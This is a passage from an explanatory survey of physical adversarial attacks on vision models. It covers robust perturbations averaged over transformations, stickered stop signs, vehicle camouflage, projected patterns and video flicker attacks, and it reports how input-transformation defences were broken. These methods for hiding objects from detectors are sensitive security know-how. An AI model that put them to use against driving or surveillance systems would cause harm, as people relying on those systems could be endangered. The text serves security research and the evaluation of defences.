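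A perturbation that works in all three views needs larger changes. In the same example, if the label changed only at a rise of 5, an attacker interested in just the front view would need changes of 0.56 units (5/9). Reaching 5 in all three views would take changes of at least 1.67 units (5/3), which are three times as large and easier to see.

Athalye and colleagues report the same trade-off in real networks. A perturbation that only has to withstand rotations of up to 30° can be smaller than one that must also withstand shifting and rescaling. If the range of transformations is too wide, no perturbation can withstand all of them. For example, none can withstand a transformation that replaces every pixel with a random value.

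A pattern optimised for the average loss could in principle fail in one difficult view to do better in the others. The usual loss discourages this because it is the negative logarithm of the target label's probability. A view's loss is 4.6 when that probability is 1% but only 0.1 when it is 90%, so the failing views dominate the average. But a condition that the software rarely draws still has little influence on the pattern.

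### What the software varies

For flat images, Athalye and colleagues varied size, rotation, position, brightness and noise. For printed objects, they added errors in each colour and varied the lighting from half to double its normal strength. Later attacks simulated more conditions. *Fooling the Eyes of Autonomous Vehicles* (2022), a study of traffic-sign recognition, added blur to imitate a shaking camera and changes in resolution to imitate distance.

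The software usually varies the background too, pasting the object into a different picture at each step so that the pattern can't rely on one background. Zhao and colleagues argue that the choice of pictures matters, because a detector recognises a stop sign more readily when it stands on a pole beside a road. A pattern that works against arbitrary backgrounds may therefore fail where the sign belongs. They placed the object in scenes where people would expect to find it, which exposes weak patterns during the optimisation so that it can strengthen them.

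### A turtle that the classifier took for a rifle

Athalye and colleagues started from the observation that ordinary perturbations often stop working after slight changes to the image. They took this from earlier work, including that of Lu and colleagues, rather than measuring it themselves. Jan and colleagues compared attacks directly in their printing experiment, where a plain iterative attack scored 0% and EOT scored 78%.

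"Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples" first tested EOT on 1,000 image files, each with a randomly chosen target label, using the classifier Inception v3. Each perturbed image went through 1,000 random transformations, and on average the classifier gave the target label after 96.4% of them. That figure includes transformations after which the classifier would have mislabelled the original image too, since it labelled the transformed originals correctly only 70% of the time. Such errors can't explain the result, because the originals received the target label just 0.01% of the time.

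For the physical test they made a turtle and a baseball on a colour 3D printer, with a perturbation covering the whole surface. To compute it, they treated the rendering of the object from different sides as one of the transformations. They then walked around each object and took 100 photographs:

| Object | Target label | Target label given | Another wrong label | Correct label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
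| Turtle | Rifle | 82% | 16% | 2% |
| Baseball | Espresso | 59% | 31% | 10% |

The classifier labelled the unperturbed prints correctly every time. When it did not give the perturbed prints the target label, it often gave one related to the target, such as revolver or holster for the turtle and bakery for the baseball.

This was a large advance on flat prints photographed from the front, but it covered only two objects and one classifier from 2015. The simulated camera distance also varied by only 20% from nearest to farthest. Athalye and colleagues concluded that adversarial objects are a practical concern for real systems. Their experiment couldn't show this for a car approaching a sign from 60 m, because the objects had to fool the classifier from many directions but at nearly the same apparent size.

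The perturbations also changed each pixel's colour about a hundred times as much, on average, for 200 simulated three-dimensional objects as for the flat images. The two tests used different objects and different weights λ, so the ratio is only a rough guide to how much larger a perturbation must be to cover every side of an object.

### The first physical attacks on detectors

By then, Lu and colleagues had argued that moving cameras make adversarial signs harmless to detectors. They repeated the argument in October 2017 in *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs*, after finding that a detector still recognised the stickered signs that Eykholt and colleagues had used to fool classifiers. Two months later, they presented a counterexample to their own argument in their next paper.

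For that attack, Lu and colleagues filmed stop signs from an approaching camera and took five frames from each video. They matched the corners of the signs by hand so that one pattern could be mapped onto every frame. They then adjusted the pattern to lower the highest stop-sign score that the detector Faster R-CNN gave in each frame, averaged over the frames. This is the same averaging as in EOT, but over real frames instead of simulated ones.

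They printed three patterns, fixed them to a real sign and drove past. All three had worked reliably when software pasted them into video. The physical results were much weaker:

| Pattern | Frames in which the detector found the perturbed sign | Frames in which it found a clean sign |
|---|---|---|
| First | 121 of 185 (65%) | 109 of 187 (58%) |
| Second | 86 of 201 (43%) | 77 of 159 (48%) |
| Third, with extreme changes | 78 of 209 (37%) | 151 of 205 (74%) |

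Only the third pattern made a clear difference overall, and its effect depended on distance. In the combined counts, the detector found the perturbed sign in 16% of both the far and middle-distance frames, compared with 56% and 78% for the clean sign. Up close, it found the perturbed sign in 81% of frames and the clean one in 91%. The clean signs were smaller, which made them harder to detect, so these figures may understate the effect.

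The attack's best run was in front of trees, where the detector found the bright version of this pattern in 1 of 35 frames. Lu and colleagues admitted that poor contrast with the tree may have helped. Chen, Cornelius and colleagues (2018) raised the same objection in *ShapeShifter*, noting that even people would find the sign hard to see. They set out to make an attack that worked against an ordinary background.

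Faster R-CNN first proposes regions of the image that may contain an object, then classifies each region. Several overlapping regions usually cover one sign, so an attack has to mislead all of them. Chen and colleagues averaged the loss over the proposed regions and over random backgrounds, sizes and rotations. They used a mask to restrict the perturbation to the red part of the sign, which left the white lettering readable.

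Each printed stop sign was photographed indoors from 15 positions, 1.5 to 12 m away. The strongest pattern made the detector report a person in 13 of the 15 photographs. A second pattern made it report a sports ball, as intended, in only 6 photographs and a cake in 8 others. Both patterns kept the detector from reporting a stop sign in 14 photographs, but fainter versions did so in only 2 and 8, respectively.

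The failures show that the attack depends closely on which conditions the software simulated. Chen and colleagues did not simulate the distortion caused by an angled view. In the photographs taken from 60° to the side, the detector recognised all three strong patterns as stop signs, with confidences of 0.70 to 0.93.

For a drive-by test in a car park, they set a perturbed sign beside a real one and approached from about 60 m at up to 24 km/h. The detector found the real sign in every frame. These are its results for the perturbed signs, counting only detections with a confidence of at least 30%:

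| Pattern | Frames | Stop sign | Intended object | Other object | Nothing detected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person | 405 | 1 | 190 | 0 | 214 |
| Sports ball | 445 | 0 | 161 | 0 | 284 |
| Any wrong label | 367 | 0 | – | 6 | 361 |

In one of the 161 frames, the detector also reported an apple. A majority vote over recent frames would not have recovered the stop sign in any of these runs. However, the patterns were unreliable against other detectors. Chen and colleagues tested seven other detectors on the 15 indoor photographs of the untargeted pattern, and each found a stop sign in at least 12.

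In *Physical Adversarial Examples for Object Detectors*, Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2018) attacked YOLO v2, which divides an image into a 19 by 19 grid and predicts boxes from each cell. The pattern had to work in any of these cells, so they placed and rotated the sign at random throughout the optimisation. They also replaced the limit on the size of the perturbation δ with a total variation penalty, because the earlier patterns were too pixelated to work from a distance.

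They filmed a full-size poster and a pair of rectangular stickers from 9 m away until the sign left the picture. They then ran the detector they had attacked, and also Faster R-CNN, on the videos. These are the shares of all frames in which each detector missed the sign:

| Detector | Poster, indoors | Poster, outdoors | Stickers, indoors | Stickers, outdoors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLO v2 | 85.6% | 72.5% | 85.0% | 63.5% |
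| Faster R-CNN | 85.9% | 40.2% | 58.9% | 18.9% |

The sticker results matter most here, because Lu and colleagues had found that perturbations confined to part of a sign worked only occasionally. But the attack's success rates include every frame in which the detector missed the sign, and Eykholt and colleagues report no rate for a clean sign under the same conditions. Faster R-CNN also counted a sign as detected only if its confidence was at least 80%, so a sign it recognised at 75% counts as a success for the attack.

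These experiments showed that camera movement alone does not protect detectors. They did not contradict the original observation about perturbations computed for a single view, because every successful attack had averaged over many views and used large, visible changes. The detectors tested date from 2015 and 2016, but newer ones share the weakness. In 2024, Cheng and colleagues' printed patch hid most pedestrians from YOLOv5 at distances of 15 to 28 m.

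### Noise, compression and resizing as a defence

If printing and photographing an image destroys many perturbations, a defender can imitate that damage in software by compressing, smoothing or randomly resizing each image before the model receives it. The aim is to disrupt the perturbation more than the object's appearance.

Early results for defences that transform the input image looked excellent. *Countering Adversarial Images using Input Transformations* (Guo, Rana and colleagues, 2017) tested JPEG compression, coarser pixel values, smoothing, and rebuilding an image from small pieces of clean photographs. The best defence stopped 90% of strong black-box attacks and 60% of strong "gray-box" attacks, in which the attacker knows the classifier but not the defence.

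Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *Mitigating Adversarial Effects Through Randomization*, enlarged each image by a random amount and put it at a random position within a slightly larger black frame, which gave 12,528 possible results per image. On 5,000 images that Inception v3 had labelled correctly, the defence lowered accuracy by 2.7 points. Against the attack from *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, it raised accuracy from 0% to 96.9%. Against a one-step attack, it raised accuracy only from 33.0% to 52.4%. In Kurakin and colleagues' photographs, too, the finely tuned iterative perturbations had been the most easily destroyed.

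Combined with adversarial training (training the model on perturbed images), the method came second among 107 teams in a contest described in *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* (2018). Xie and colleagues called it "computationally impossible" for an attacker to optimise over all 12,528 patterns.

Lu and colleagues had meanwhile tested two simple operations on their own signs: smoothing the image, and halving its resolution before enlarging it again. Either one restored detection for all ten perturbations computed on a single image, but neither helped much with patterns computed over many views. Faster R-CNN detected the extreme printed pattern in 78 of 209 frames with neither operation, in 72 after the change of resolution and in 85 after smoothing.

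Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) gave the general reply in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*. They treated the defender's random resizing as one more set of viewing conditions and applied EOT to it. An attacker doesn't need to try every pattern, because a modest random sample, redrawn at each step, gives a usable estimate of the average gradient. With changes of at most 8 levels out of 255, they reduced the defended classifier's accuracy to 0%, compared with 32.8% under Xie and colleagues' own strongest attack. They counted an attack as successful only if the classifier was wrong in all ten of ten random trials.

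Compression needs a different method because rounding makes the gradient unusable. If the software rounds both 0.31 and 0.33 to 0.3, a small change in the pixel appears to have no effect. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner ran the real compression when they computed the model's output, but calculated the gradient as if the compression had left the image unchanged. This approximation is good enough because a useful defence must leave the image looking almost the same. Combined with EOT, the method reduced accuracy to 0% for the strongest of Guo and colleagues' defences.

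"Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security" examined nine defences from one 2018 conference and found that seven relied on making the gradient hard to compute. Its attacks broke six of these completely and one partly. Adversarial training held up better, though a network trained this way on small images kept only 47% accuracy under attack.

These were digital attacks that controlled every pixel, so they don't show how well a printed pattern would survive random resizing. The principle also applies to physical attacks, because the attacker already averages over sizes and positions. A randomised defence widens the range that the pattern must cover, which may force the attacker to make it larger or more visible. The defence still stops perturbations whose maker didn't expect it, as the tests on single images show.

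Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) report in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* that defences which add noise inside the network often owe much of their apparent strength to hidden gradients. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner had listed warning signs of this in 2018, such as a one-step attack outperforming an iterative one. Other researchers came to treat the absence of five such signs as proof that a defence was sound, but Popovic and colleagues showed that a defence can pass this test and still depend on hidden gradients. An attack designed specifically against the defence is a more convincing test.

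### What a flat overlay leaves out

EOT makes a pattern robust only to the conditions in the sample. Most attacks simulate those conditions by distorting a flat picture and pasting it into a photograph, which works well for a flat object such as a stop sign but poorly for a curved one.

When a striped sticker 6 cm wide is wrapped around a mug 8 cm across and seen from the front, the stripes at its edges appear at 73% of their full width and the middle stripe at 100%, ignoring perspective. A flat overlay of the same apparent width would show every stripe at 91%. If the camera moves 45° around the mug, the far edge of the sticker appears at only 4% of its width, but the flat overlay still shows it at 64%. An optimisation that uses the flat overlay therefore relies on stripes that the camera can barely record.

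Lighting causes a similar error. The software usually brightens or darkens the whole overlay by one factor, but a real shadow may cover only half of it. In the linear example, this would weaken the pattern's effect no more than dimming the whole pattern a little. But a deep network may also respond to the edge of the shadow, which never appeared during the optimisation.

Most overlays also show the whole object, whereas real objects pass behind branches and leave the picture. This weakened the sticker attack in Eykholt and colleagues' videos, where YOLO v2 began to detect the stickered sign again as soon as part of it moved out of view. The poster didn't have this weakness, probably because some of its pattern was always visible. Partial views aren't simple to simulate, and *Fooling the Eyes of Autonomous Vehicles* kept the whole sign inside the picture because the optimisation had difficulty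 converging when part of it was cut off.

Wide random ranges can make up for some of this inaccuracy. Athalye and colleagues' 3D printer reproduced colours badly, and the error differed from one print to the next. They included large random colour shifts in the optimisation instead of modelling the printer. The turtle still fooled the classifier, but they expected that a more accurate model of the printing would have allowed a smaller perturbation.

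## Three-dimensional models of the object and its lighting

A flat overlay suits a car even less than a mug, because a camera may see the car from any side. A square patch on a car's left door appears at least half its full width only when the camera is within 60° of facing the door. That range covers a third of the directions around the car, and a camera on the other side can't see the patch at all. *DTA* (Suryanto, Kim and colleagues, 2022) therefore covers the whole body with a pattern, which researchers call adversarial camouflage.

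The attacker needs a three-dimensional model of the car to put such a pattern into a photograph. A single homography is not enough because the bonnet, roof and doors face different ways, so each needs its own distortion, and different panels come into view as the camera moves around the car.

### Painting the model

In most such models, small triangles form the car's surface, and a flat image called the texture map stores the colors of its paint. Each triangle has a fixed place on the map, as each piece of a shirt has a place on the cutting pattern.

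Write T for the texture map, c for a camera position and a kind of light, and R(T, c) for the rendered car. At each step the software draws a new c, renders the car, and uses its silhouette as the mask M to place it in a background B seen from the same position:

image = M·R(T, c) + (1 − M)·B

The detector scores this image, and the software traces the gradient of the score back through the renderer to the paint. Suppose one pixel shows a point on a door that receives half the full light, and brightening the pixel by one unit would lower the detector's score by 0.02. Brightening the paint at that point by one unit brightens the pixel by half a unit, so it lowers the score by 0.01. Averaging this gradient over many draws of c is EOT with the renderer as the transformation.

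Tracing the gradient back requires a differentiable renderer, which can calculate how each pixel depends on each point of paint. Game engines render realistic cars but can't calculate this. Early attacks instead trained a second network to imitate the engine and the detector together, or evolved patterns through trial and error. Suryanto and colleagues consider both approaches weaker than attacks that use gradients.

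### Putting the scene's light on the car

The first differentiable renderers used for camouflage lit the car with their own simple light source. When the rendered car was pasted into a street scene, its surroundings cast no shadows on it and its windscreen was opaque. The optimisation therefore fitted the pattern to a car unlike any that a camera would photograph.

For DTA, Suryanto and colleagues used a game engine to render the same cars in many plain colours, then trained a network to predict how the image changes with the paint. For each pixel, the network estimates a multiplier for the paint colour and a value to add to the result. The multiplier is small in shadow, and the added value is large where the surface reflects the sky. These operations are differentiable, so the attack can compute gradients while using realistic lighting.

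DTA handled shape more crudely, repeating a square pattern over the car by rotating and scaling a flat image, which fits curved panels badly. *ACTIVE* (Suryanto, Kim and colleagues, 2023) instead projected the pattern onto the surface from three directions, so that one pattern could cover any car. It also randomly varied the brightness and contrast of the finished images. To make the car less conspicuous, it adapted the non-printability score, replacing the printer's colours with the most common colours in the background.

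Zhou, Lyu and colleagues (2024), in *RAUCA*, added weather. They used CARLA, a driving simulator, to produce streets with four heights of the sun and four densities of fog, and trained a network to apply the same conditions to the rendered car. They then tested the varied weather and the new renderer separately, using the detector YOLOv3. The results are average precision for cars on a scale of 0 to 1, so lower values are better for the attacker:

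| Weather during the optimisation | Renderer with its own light | Renderer that applies the scene's light |
|---|---|---|
| One kind | 0.60 | 0.42 |
| Sixteen kinds | 0.64 | 0.30 |

Varied weather helped only when the renderer also applied its effects to the car. The older renderer did not, and with it varied weather made the camouflage slightly worse, probably because a clearly lit car looks even less realistic against a foggy street than against a sunny one.

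In an extended version, *Toward Robust and Accurate Adversarial Camouflage Generation against Vehicle Detectors*, Zhou, Lyu and colleagues (2024) optimised every point of the texture map directly and gave the simulated car the surface of a printed sticker instead of car paint. In simulated weather that the optimisation had not included, average precision across six detectors was 0.230 with ACTIVE and 0.084 with the new camouflage. On real model cars, it was 0.497 and 0.448 respectively. The new camouflage's advantage shrank from 0.146 to 0.049, which suggests that much of it depended on the simulator.

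### A model built from photographs

Lou and colleagues tried to narrow this gap with R-PGA, which builds the car from photographs using 3D Gaussian splatting. This technique represents an object as many soft-edged blobs, each with a position, a size along three axes, a rotation, an opacity and a colour. The software starts from a rough cloud of points and adjusts the blobs until pictures of them match the photographs. It can then draw the object from viewpoints missing from the photographs.

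To draw a pixel, the software blends the blobs along the line of sight, from front to back. If the front blob has an opacity of 0.6, it supplies 60% of the pixel's colour. A blob behind it with an opacity of 0.5 supplies half of the remaining 40%, or 20%. The gradient divides in the same proportions, so the renderer is differentiable.

Ordinary splatting lets a blob's colour change with the viewing direction, because real surfaces shine from some angles and not from others. An attack can exploit this by making the same blob dark from the left and bright from the right, which no printed sticker can do. Lou and colleagues ran into this problem with their earlier method.

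Their solution is to separate the surface from the light. Each blob gets its own colour (albedo), a roughness, a metallic value and a direction that it faces. A panorama called an environment map records how much light arrives from each direction. The attack changes only the albedo, and the software can relight the car by swapping the panorama. For a matt surface and a single distant lamp, the calculation reduces to

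pixel value = albedo × strength of the light × cos θ

where θ is the angle between the direction of the lamp and the direction the surface faces.

If a pattern has light and dark patches with albedos of 0.9 and 0.1, and the sun is 75° above the horizon, the patches differ in brightness by 0.77 on a level roof but by at most 0.21 on an upright door. With the sun at 15°, the difference is 0.21 on the roof and at most 0.77 on the door. A change in the sun's height weakens or strengthens the whole pattern on a flat sign, but on a car it moves the contrast from one panel to another, so a pattern that relies on the roof at noon has to rely on the doors in the evening.

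Relighting the car also requires relighting the street behind it. Lou and colleagues generate matching backgrounds with an image-translation network trained on 21,600 pairs of images from the CARLA simulator. They criticise earlier attacks for relying on CARLA, but their own method still partly depends on it.

They also changed how the software draws viewing conditions. Plain EOT draws easy and hard conditions equally often, and the easy ones can dominate the early steps. R-PGA keeps a running score sᵢ of how badly the attack has done under each condition, and draws condition i with probability

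P(i) = exp(sᵢ/τ) ÷ Σⱼ exp(sⱼ/τ)

where τ controls how strongly it favours the hard ones. With three conditions that score 3, 1 and 1, and τ equal to 1, it draws the hard condition 79% of the time instead of 33%. Lou and colleagues prove that this amounts to minimising τ·log Σ exp(sᵢ/τ). In the example that quantity is 3.24, close to the worst score of 3 and far above the average of 1.67. The proof uses the current losses, whereas the software uses running averages, so in practice the match is approximate.

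In simulation, average precision across six detectors was 0.068 with the complete method. It rose to 0.126 without relighting, 0.107 without the generated backgrounds and 0.097 without the preference for hard conditions.

### Model cars in three kinds of light

For the physical test, Lou and colleagues printed camouflage from six methods as stickers for a 1:24 model car. They took about 1,200 photographs per method from all around the car, in strong, normal and low light. These are YOLOv3's average precisions:

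| Camouflage | Strong light | Normal light | Low light | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.909 | 0.913 | 0.917 | 0.913 |
| DTA | 0.787 | 0.804 | 0.907 | 0.833 |
| GRAC | 0.614 | 0.450 | 0.816 | 0.627 |
| GCAC | 0.635 | 0.235 | 0.815 | 0.562 |
| Extended RAUCA | 0.361 | 0.221 | 0.453 | 0.345 |
| ACTIVE | 0.347 | 0.243 | 0.396 | 0.328 |
| R-PGA | 0.303 | 0.185 | 0.364 | 0.284 |

GCAC, a 2025 camouflage method that reduces conflicts between views, was nearly as effective as the best methods in normal light, but in low light the detector found the car almost as reliably as if it had no camouflage. The detector found the unpainted car about equally well in all three kinds of light, so the low light weakened the pattern without making the car itself easier to detect.

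Modelling light does not guarantee that an attack will work in low light. GRAC, also from 2025, models how light interacts with the car, but it also failed in low light. ACTIVE held up much better, though its optimisation did not vary the weather. Its random changes to brightness and contrast may have helped, but the test did not isolate their effect. Even R-PGA was less effective in low light, where the average precision of detection was nearly twice as high as in normal light.

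Lou and colleagues report a lead of 0.061 over the extended version of RAUCA, which they call the best competing method. But ACTIVE does better than the extended RAUCA in their table, and their lead over ACTIVE is 0.044. That is a small margin for a single model car, and printing a second set of stickers could change it.

Comparing tests gives more reason for caution. All three of these used YOLOv3 and small model cars:

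| Test | Scale | No camouflage | DTA | ACTIVE | The researchers' own method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhou and colleagues, RAUCA | 1:12 | 0.770 | 0.339 | 0.231 | 0.195 |
| Zhou and colleagues, extended RAUCA | 1:12 | 0.863 | 0.591 | 0.427 | 0.298 |
| Lou and colleagues, R-PGA | 1:24 | 0.913 | 0.833 | 0.328 | 0.284 |

DTA looks strong in the first test and nearly useless in the last. The methods rank in the same order each time, but the absolute figures depend heavily on the car, the camera positions and the light. The effect of darkness also varies. In the first test, RAUCA's camouflage worked better at night (0.137) than at noon (0.252), although the detector was also worse at finding the unpainted car at night.

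Tests on a small model leave out many of the conditions a real car would face. Lou and colleagues placed the camera 20 to 50 cm from the model, equivalent to 4.8 to 12 m from a full-size car, which is too close for haze to matter. They also photographed the model from 30° and 60° above. At full size, the camera would be about 2.4 to 10 m higher than the car, which suits a camera on a lamp post better than one behind a windscreen. A sticker for a 20 cm model also needs far less printing and fitting than a wrap for a real car.

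The choice of detector also limits the result. YOLOv3 dates from 2018, and Lou and colleagues computed their camouflage on the same model, so this was a white-box test. They tried two stronger detectors from 2022, DINO and GLIP, only in simulation. R-PGA lowered average precision from 0.525 to 0.023 on YOLOv3, but only from 0.899 to 0.742 on DINO and from 0.939 to 0.675 on GLIP. Both newer detectors still found the car most of the time. The camouflage transferred poorly to them, but an attacker who optimised against them directly might do better, so these figures do not show that newer detectors are safe.

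### Projected light instead of paint

A projector can put the pattern on an object without altering the object, and can remove it instantly. Biton and colleagues hid a cup this way. *VIPA* (Han, Deng and Huang, 2026) later optimised a faint pattern for many camera positions at once.

In one projector-based attack, researchers photographed each scene from 18 positions under several projected test patterns and used the photographs to build a splatting model, which represents the scene as flat blobs. The model included the projector's blur and brightness, the surface's response and the light already in the room. The optimisation then adjusted a single pattern to fool three classifiers from all 18 positions. Whenever the pattern fooled the classifiers confidently enough and the colour change exceeded a set limit, the next step made the pattern fainter.

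The resulting colour change averaged about 1.6 on the CIEDE2000 scale, barely enough for a person to see. The printer that Shrestha and colleagues measured had a median error nine times as large, so it could not have reproduced such a faint pattern reliably.

Han and colleagues tested five scenes from 20 new camera positions each. The pattern caused a wrong label 75% of the time and the chosen label 32% of the time. The best earlier projector attacks in their comparison, which optimised for one position, reached 58% and 19%. In three other scenes, they varied the number of positions used in the optimisation:

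| Camera positions in the optimisation | 1 | 5 | 9 | 12 | 18 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any wrong label | 51% | 69% | 79% | 83% | 91% |
| Chosen label | 10% | 21% | 29% | 39% | 51% |

A pattern made for one position therefore loses much of its effect from other positions, as printed perturbations do. The untargeted rates are probably too high, because they include any photographs that the classifier would have mislabelled without the pattern. Results also differ between scenes, with 18 positions giving 75% in one set and 91% in the other.

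A projector lights only the side of the object that faces it, so the pattern is not visible from behind, however many positions the optimisation includes. Dark surfaces absorb much of the projector's light, and plants with dense leaves are too intricate for the software to reconstruct well.

Other light weakens the pattern further. Suppose the pattern varies the light reaching the camera by 5% in an otherwise dark room. If the room's own light is as strong as the projector's, the variation falls to 2.5%. In sunlight 100 times as strong as the projector, it falls to 0.05%, about an eighth of one step on the camera's 0–255 brightness scale, and rounding would remove most of it. Even switching the projector fully on and off would change the total light by only 1%. Han and colleagues did not vary the room light in their tests, so they did not measure how quickly their attack fails as a room gets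 brighter.

The object also has to stay still from the first calibration photograph to the end of the attack. Even a slight movement shifts the pattern on its surface, and Han and colleagues often had to restart the experiment when this happened.

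## Video: following a moving object from frame to frame

Objects in video usually move, so the attacker has to plan for a sequence of frames instead of one photograph. Many video models also give a single label, such as "juggling" or "ironing", to a whole clip of consecutive frames.

### One pattern for every frame

An attacker who can edit a video file can compute a separate perturbation for each frame. A clip of 16 frames, each 112 by 112 pixels in three colours, has 602,112 values to adjust. The attacker can also leave most frames unchanged. In *Efficient Decision-based Black-box Patch Attacks on Video Recognition*, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2023) paste patches only into key frames, chosen by how much the video changes over time. A printed pattern, however, has the same colours in every frame, and the attacker can't remove it from the frames where it doesn't help.

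Changing the pattern on a screen as the camera moves helps less than one might expect. Hoory, Shapira and colleagues (2020), in *Dynamic Adversarial Patch for Evading Object Detection Models*, attached flat screens to a parked car and switched the displayed patches by hand as the camera moved around it. They filmed from 4 m away in an underground car park and counted the frames in which the detector YOLOv2 did not report a car. Over a 45° range behind the car, their best result was 74% of frames with one patch per screen and 81% with two, though these results came from different loss functions. Switching between more patches made the attack worse, with at most 64% for three patches and 52% for four. On the car's left side, a single patch worked in 90% of frames, but switching between two worked in 12%.

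Over a 90° range, the best success rate was 80%, including frames in which the detector called the car a bus or a truck. When Hoory and colleagues optimised the patches to prevent those labels too, and no longer counted them as successes, the best rate was 72%.

Movement also changes how much of a printed pattern the camera can record. Someone who picks up a mug covers part of its sticker with a hand, then turns the rest away from the camera. If the mug crosses the picture at 500 pixels per second and each exposure lasts a fiftieth of a second, every point on the sticker smears over 10 pixels. People are harder to cover with a pattern than mugs are, because their bodies bend. Nguyen, Fernando and colleagues (2023) add in *Physical Adversarial Attacks for Surveillance* that a surveillance system may film the same person with several cameras, each with its own resolution and angle.

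### When the system combines frames

Lu and colleagues expected a majority vote over recent frames to protect a car from adversarial signs. Suppose a system labels every frame and reports the label that wins among the last five. An attack that produces the same wrong label in 40% of frames then has to succeed in at least three of the five. If each frame were an independent draw, the probability of this would be

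10 × 0.4³ × 0.6² + 5 × 0.4⁴ × 0.6 + 0.4⁵ ≈ 0.32

With a vote over 15 frames, it would fall to 0.21. The vote helps an attack that succeeds in more than half of the frames. An attack that succeeds in 60% of frames would win 68% of votes over five frames and 79% over 15.

Neighbouring frames are not independent. At 50 km/h and 30 frames per second, a car moves less than half a metre between frames, so a sign 20 m away looks only about 2% larger in the next one. The angle, light and background hardly change either, so an attack that works in one frame will probably work in the next.

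The order of the errors therefore matters as much as their number. Suppose 40 frames out of 100 have the wrong label. If the errors come in pairs, with three correct frames after each pair, any five consecutive frames contain exactly two errors and the vote is always right. If all 40 come in one block, the vote is wrong 40 times in a row, for more than a second. Cheng and colleagues' printed patch would tend to produce such a block, because it worked best over a continuous range of middle distances.

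For this reason, *Invisible Optical Adversarial Stripes on Traffic Sign against Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) calls an attack stable only if the model gives the same wrong answer in enough consecutive frames. The survey *Physical Adversarial Attacks For Camera-based Smart Systems* (2023) likewise recommends testing more than single-frame accuracy, including an attack's effect on object tracking.

A tracker links a detector's boxes from frame to frame into a path for each object, and it tolerates some missed detections. Jia, Lu and colleagues (2019), in *Fooling Detection Alone is Not Enough*, found that an attack aimed only at the detector must succeed over 98% of the time to affect the tracking. Their attack on the tracker itself, tested on driving videos, succeeded nearly 100% of the time when they altered three frames on average, compared with at most 25% for attacks on the detector alone.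 Combining frames therefore protects a system well against scattered misses, but much less against an attacker who knows how the system combines them. Products also combine frames differently, and some commercial sign-recognition systems keep a reading in memory after the sign has left the picture.

### An unknown starting frame

A model that labels clips usually works through a live video with a sliding window. It might label frames 1 to 16, then frames 9 to 24, and so on. An attacker outside the system doesn't know where each window begins, so a perturbation computed for the first frame of a clip may end up in the seventh frame.

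Li, Song and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Perturbations Against Real-Time Video Classification Systems*, measured how much a frame's perturbation depends on its position in the clip. They tested C3D, a mid-2010s classifier that takes 16 frames at a time, by computing perturbations for the same frame in clips with different starting points. When the frame was fifth in one clip and ninth in the other, the two perturbations had an average correlation of 0.39, where identical perturbations would score 1.

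Li and colleagues solved this with a perturbation that repeats in a loop. If a loop has four frames, A, B, C and D, a four-frame window always contains all of them, as ABCD, BCDA, CDAB or DABC. They trained a network to produce a 16-frame loop that worked whichever frame came first. This applies the idea behind EOT to time, with the starting frame as the varying condition. They also trained the network to disrupt recognition of one chosen action and leave the others alone, so that a stream of absurd labels would not reveal the attack.

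These are the shares of clips of the chosen action that C3D mislabelled, averaged over all possible starting points:

| Video collection | Action | Perturbation made for one start | Perturbation made for any start |
|---|---|---|---|
| UCF-101 | Applying lipstick | 68.3% | 84.0% |
| Jester | Sliding a hand to the right | 52.4% | 85.1% |
| Jester | Shaking a hand | 57.8% | 79.0% |

The rates include the few clips that C3D would have mislabelled anyway. Its accuracy was 96% on clean UCF-101 clips and 90% on clean Jester clips.

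Li and colleagues also tried adding the same perturbation to every frame, which is the closest digital equivalent to a print. It worked about as well as the changing perturbation for applying lipstick and sliding a hand, but it succeeded only 70.9% of the time for shaking a hand. They explain that this gesture involves different motion from the others, so the attack has to disrupt that motion, which is hard with a constant pattern.

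These were all still digital attacks, because the attacker had to intercept the video stream. Even the constant perturbation covered the whole picture and stayed fixed in the frame as people moved, whereas a sticker on a person would have moved with them.

### Flickering light

*Over-the-Air Adversarial Flickering Attacks against Video Recognition Networks* (Pony, Naeh and Mannor, 2020) uses a perturbation with no spatial pattern. It adds one colour to a whole frame and another to the next, so the video flickers. For I3D, a 2017 classifier that takes 90 frames and recognises 400 human actions, the perturbation consists of 270 numbers, one for each of three colour channels in each frame.

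They optimised a single flicker for all videos and tested it on video files that I3D had labelled correctly. As a control, they shuffled the same values randomly across frames and colours:

| Largest change, as a share of the full brightness range | 5% | 10% | 15% | 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computed flicker | 26.2% | 58.4% | 78.1% | 93.0% |
| Same values, shuffled | 11.9% | 22.9% | 29.3% | 42.0% |

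Any strong flicker disturbs the classifier, but the order of the changes accounts for more than half of the effect. The 93.0% rate requires the flicker to start at the same time as the clip. When Pony and colleagues optimised the flicker to work from any starting frame, much as Li and colleagues had done, the success rate was 83.1%.

They then reproduced the flicker in a room with a colour LED bulb. The bulb lights both the person and the wall behind them, so the attacker doesn't need a mask or have to follow the person's movements. In demonstrations, I3D labelled juggling as skydiving and ironing as drawing. The wrong label appeared after a delay, because the camera recorded 25 frames per second and took 3.6 seconds to fill a 90-frame clip with flickering light. The correct label was similarly slow to return.

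Pony and colleagues report no success rate for the bulb. Nguyen and colleagues, who knew of no other physical attack on action recognition in 2023, present the 93% figure as the bulb's, but that figure comes from edited video files. People can see the flicker that works on any scene, and the attacker has to control much of the light in the room. Daylight would weaken the pattern, as it weakens a projector's.

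A lamp that flickers much faster can look steady to people but leave stripes in camera images, because many cameras read their sensors one row at a time. *Invisible Perturbations* (2020) used such stripes to make classifiers output labels chosen by the attacker. In video, the stripes drift if the lamp and the camera are not synchronized. According to *Invisible Optical Adversarial Stripes on Traffic Sign against Autonomous Vehicles*, earlier attacks of this kind had worked on single frames in controlled settings but were not stable over a sequence. Its own attack on traffic-sign recognition has to keep the stripes steady on the sign while the sign moves and grows larger in the image.

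### Attaching a texture to a moving surface

A printed texture has to move with the object, so the optimisation requires the position of the object's surface in every frame. *Across Viewpoints and Time* (Xia, Ding and colleagues, October 2026) presents a method for this called TARA, which optimises one printable texture to cause errors in many different videos.

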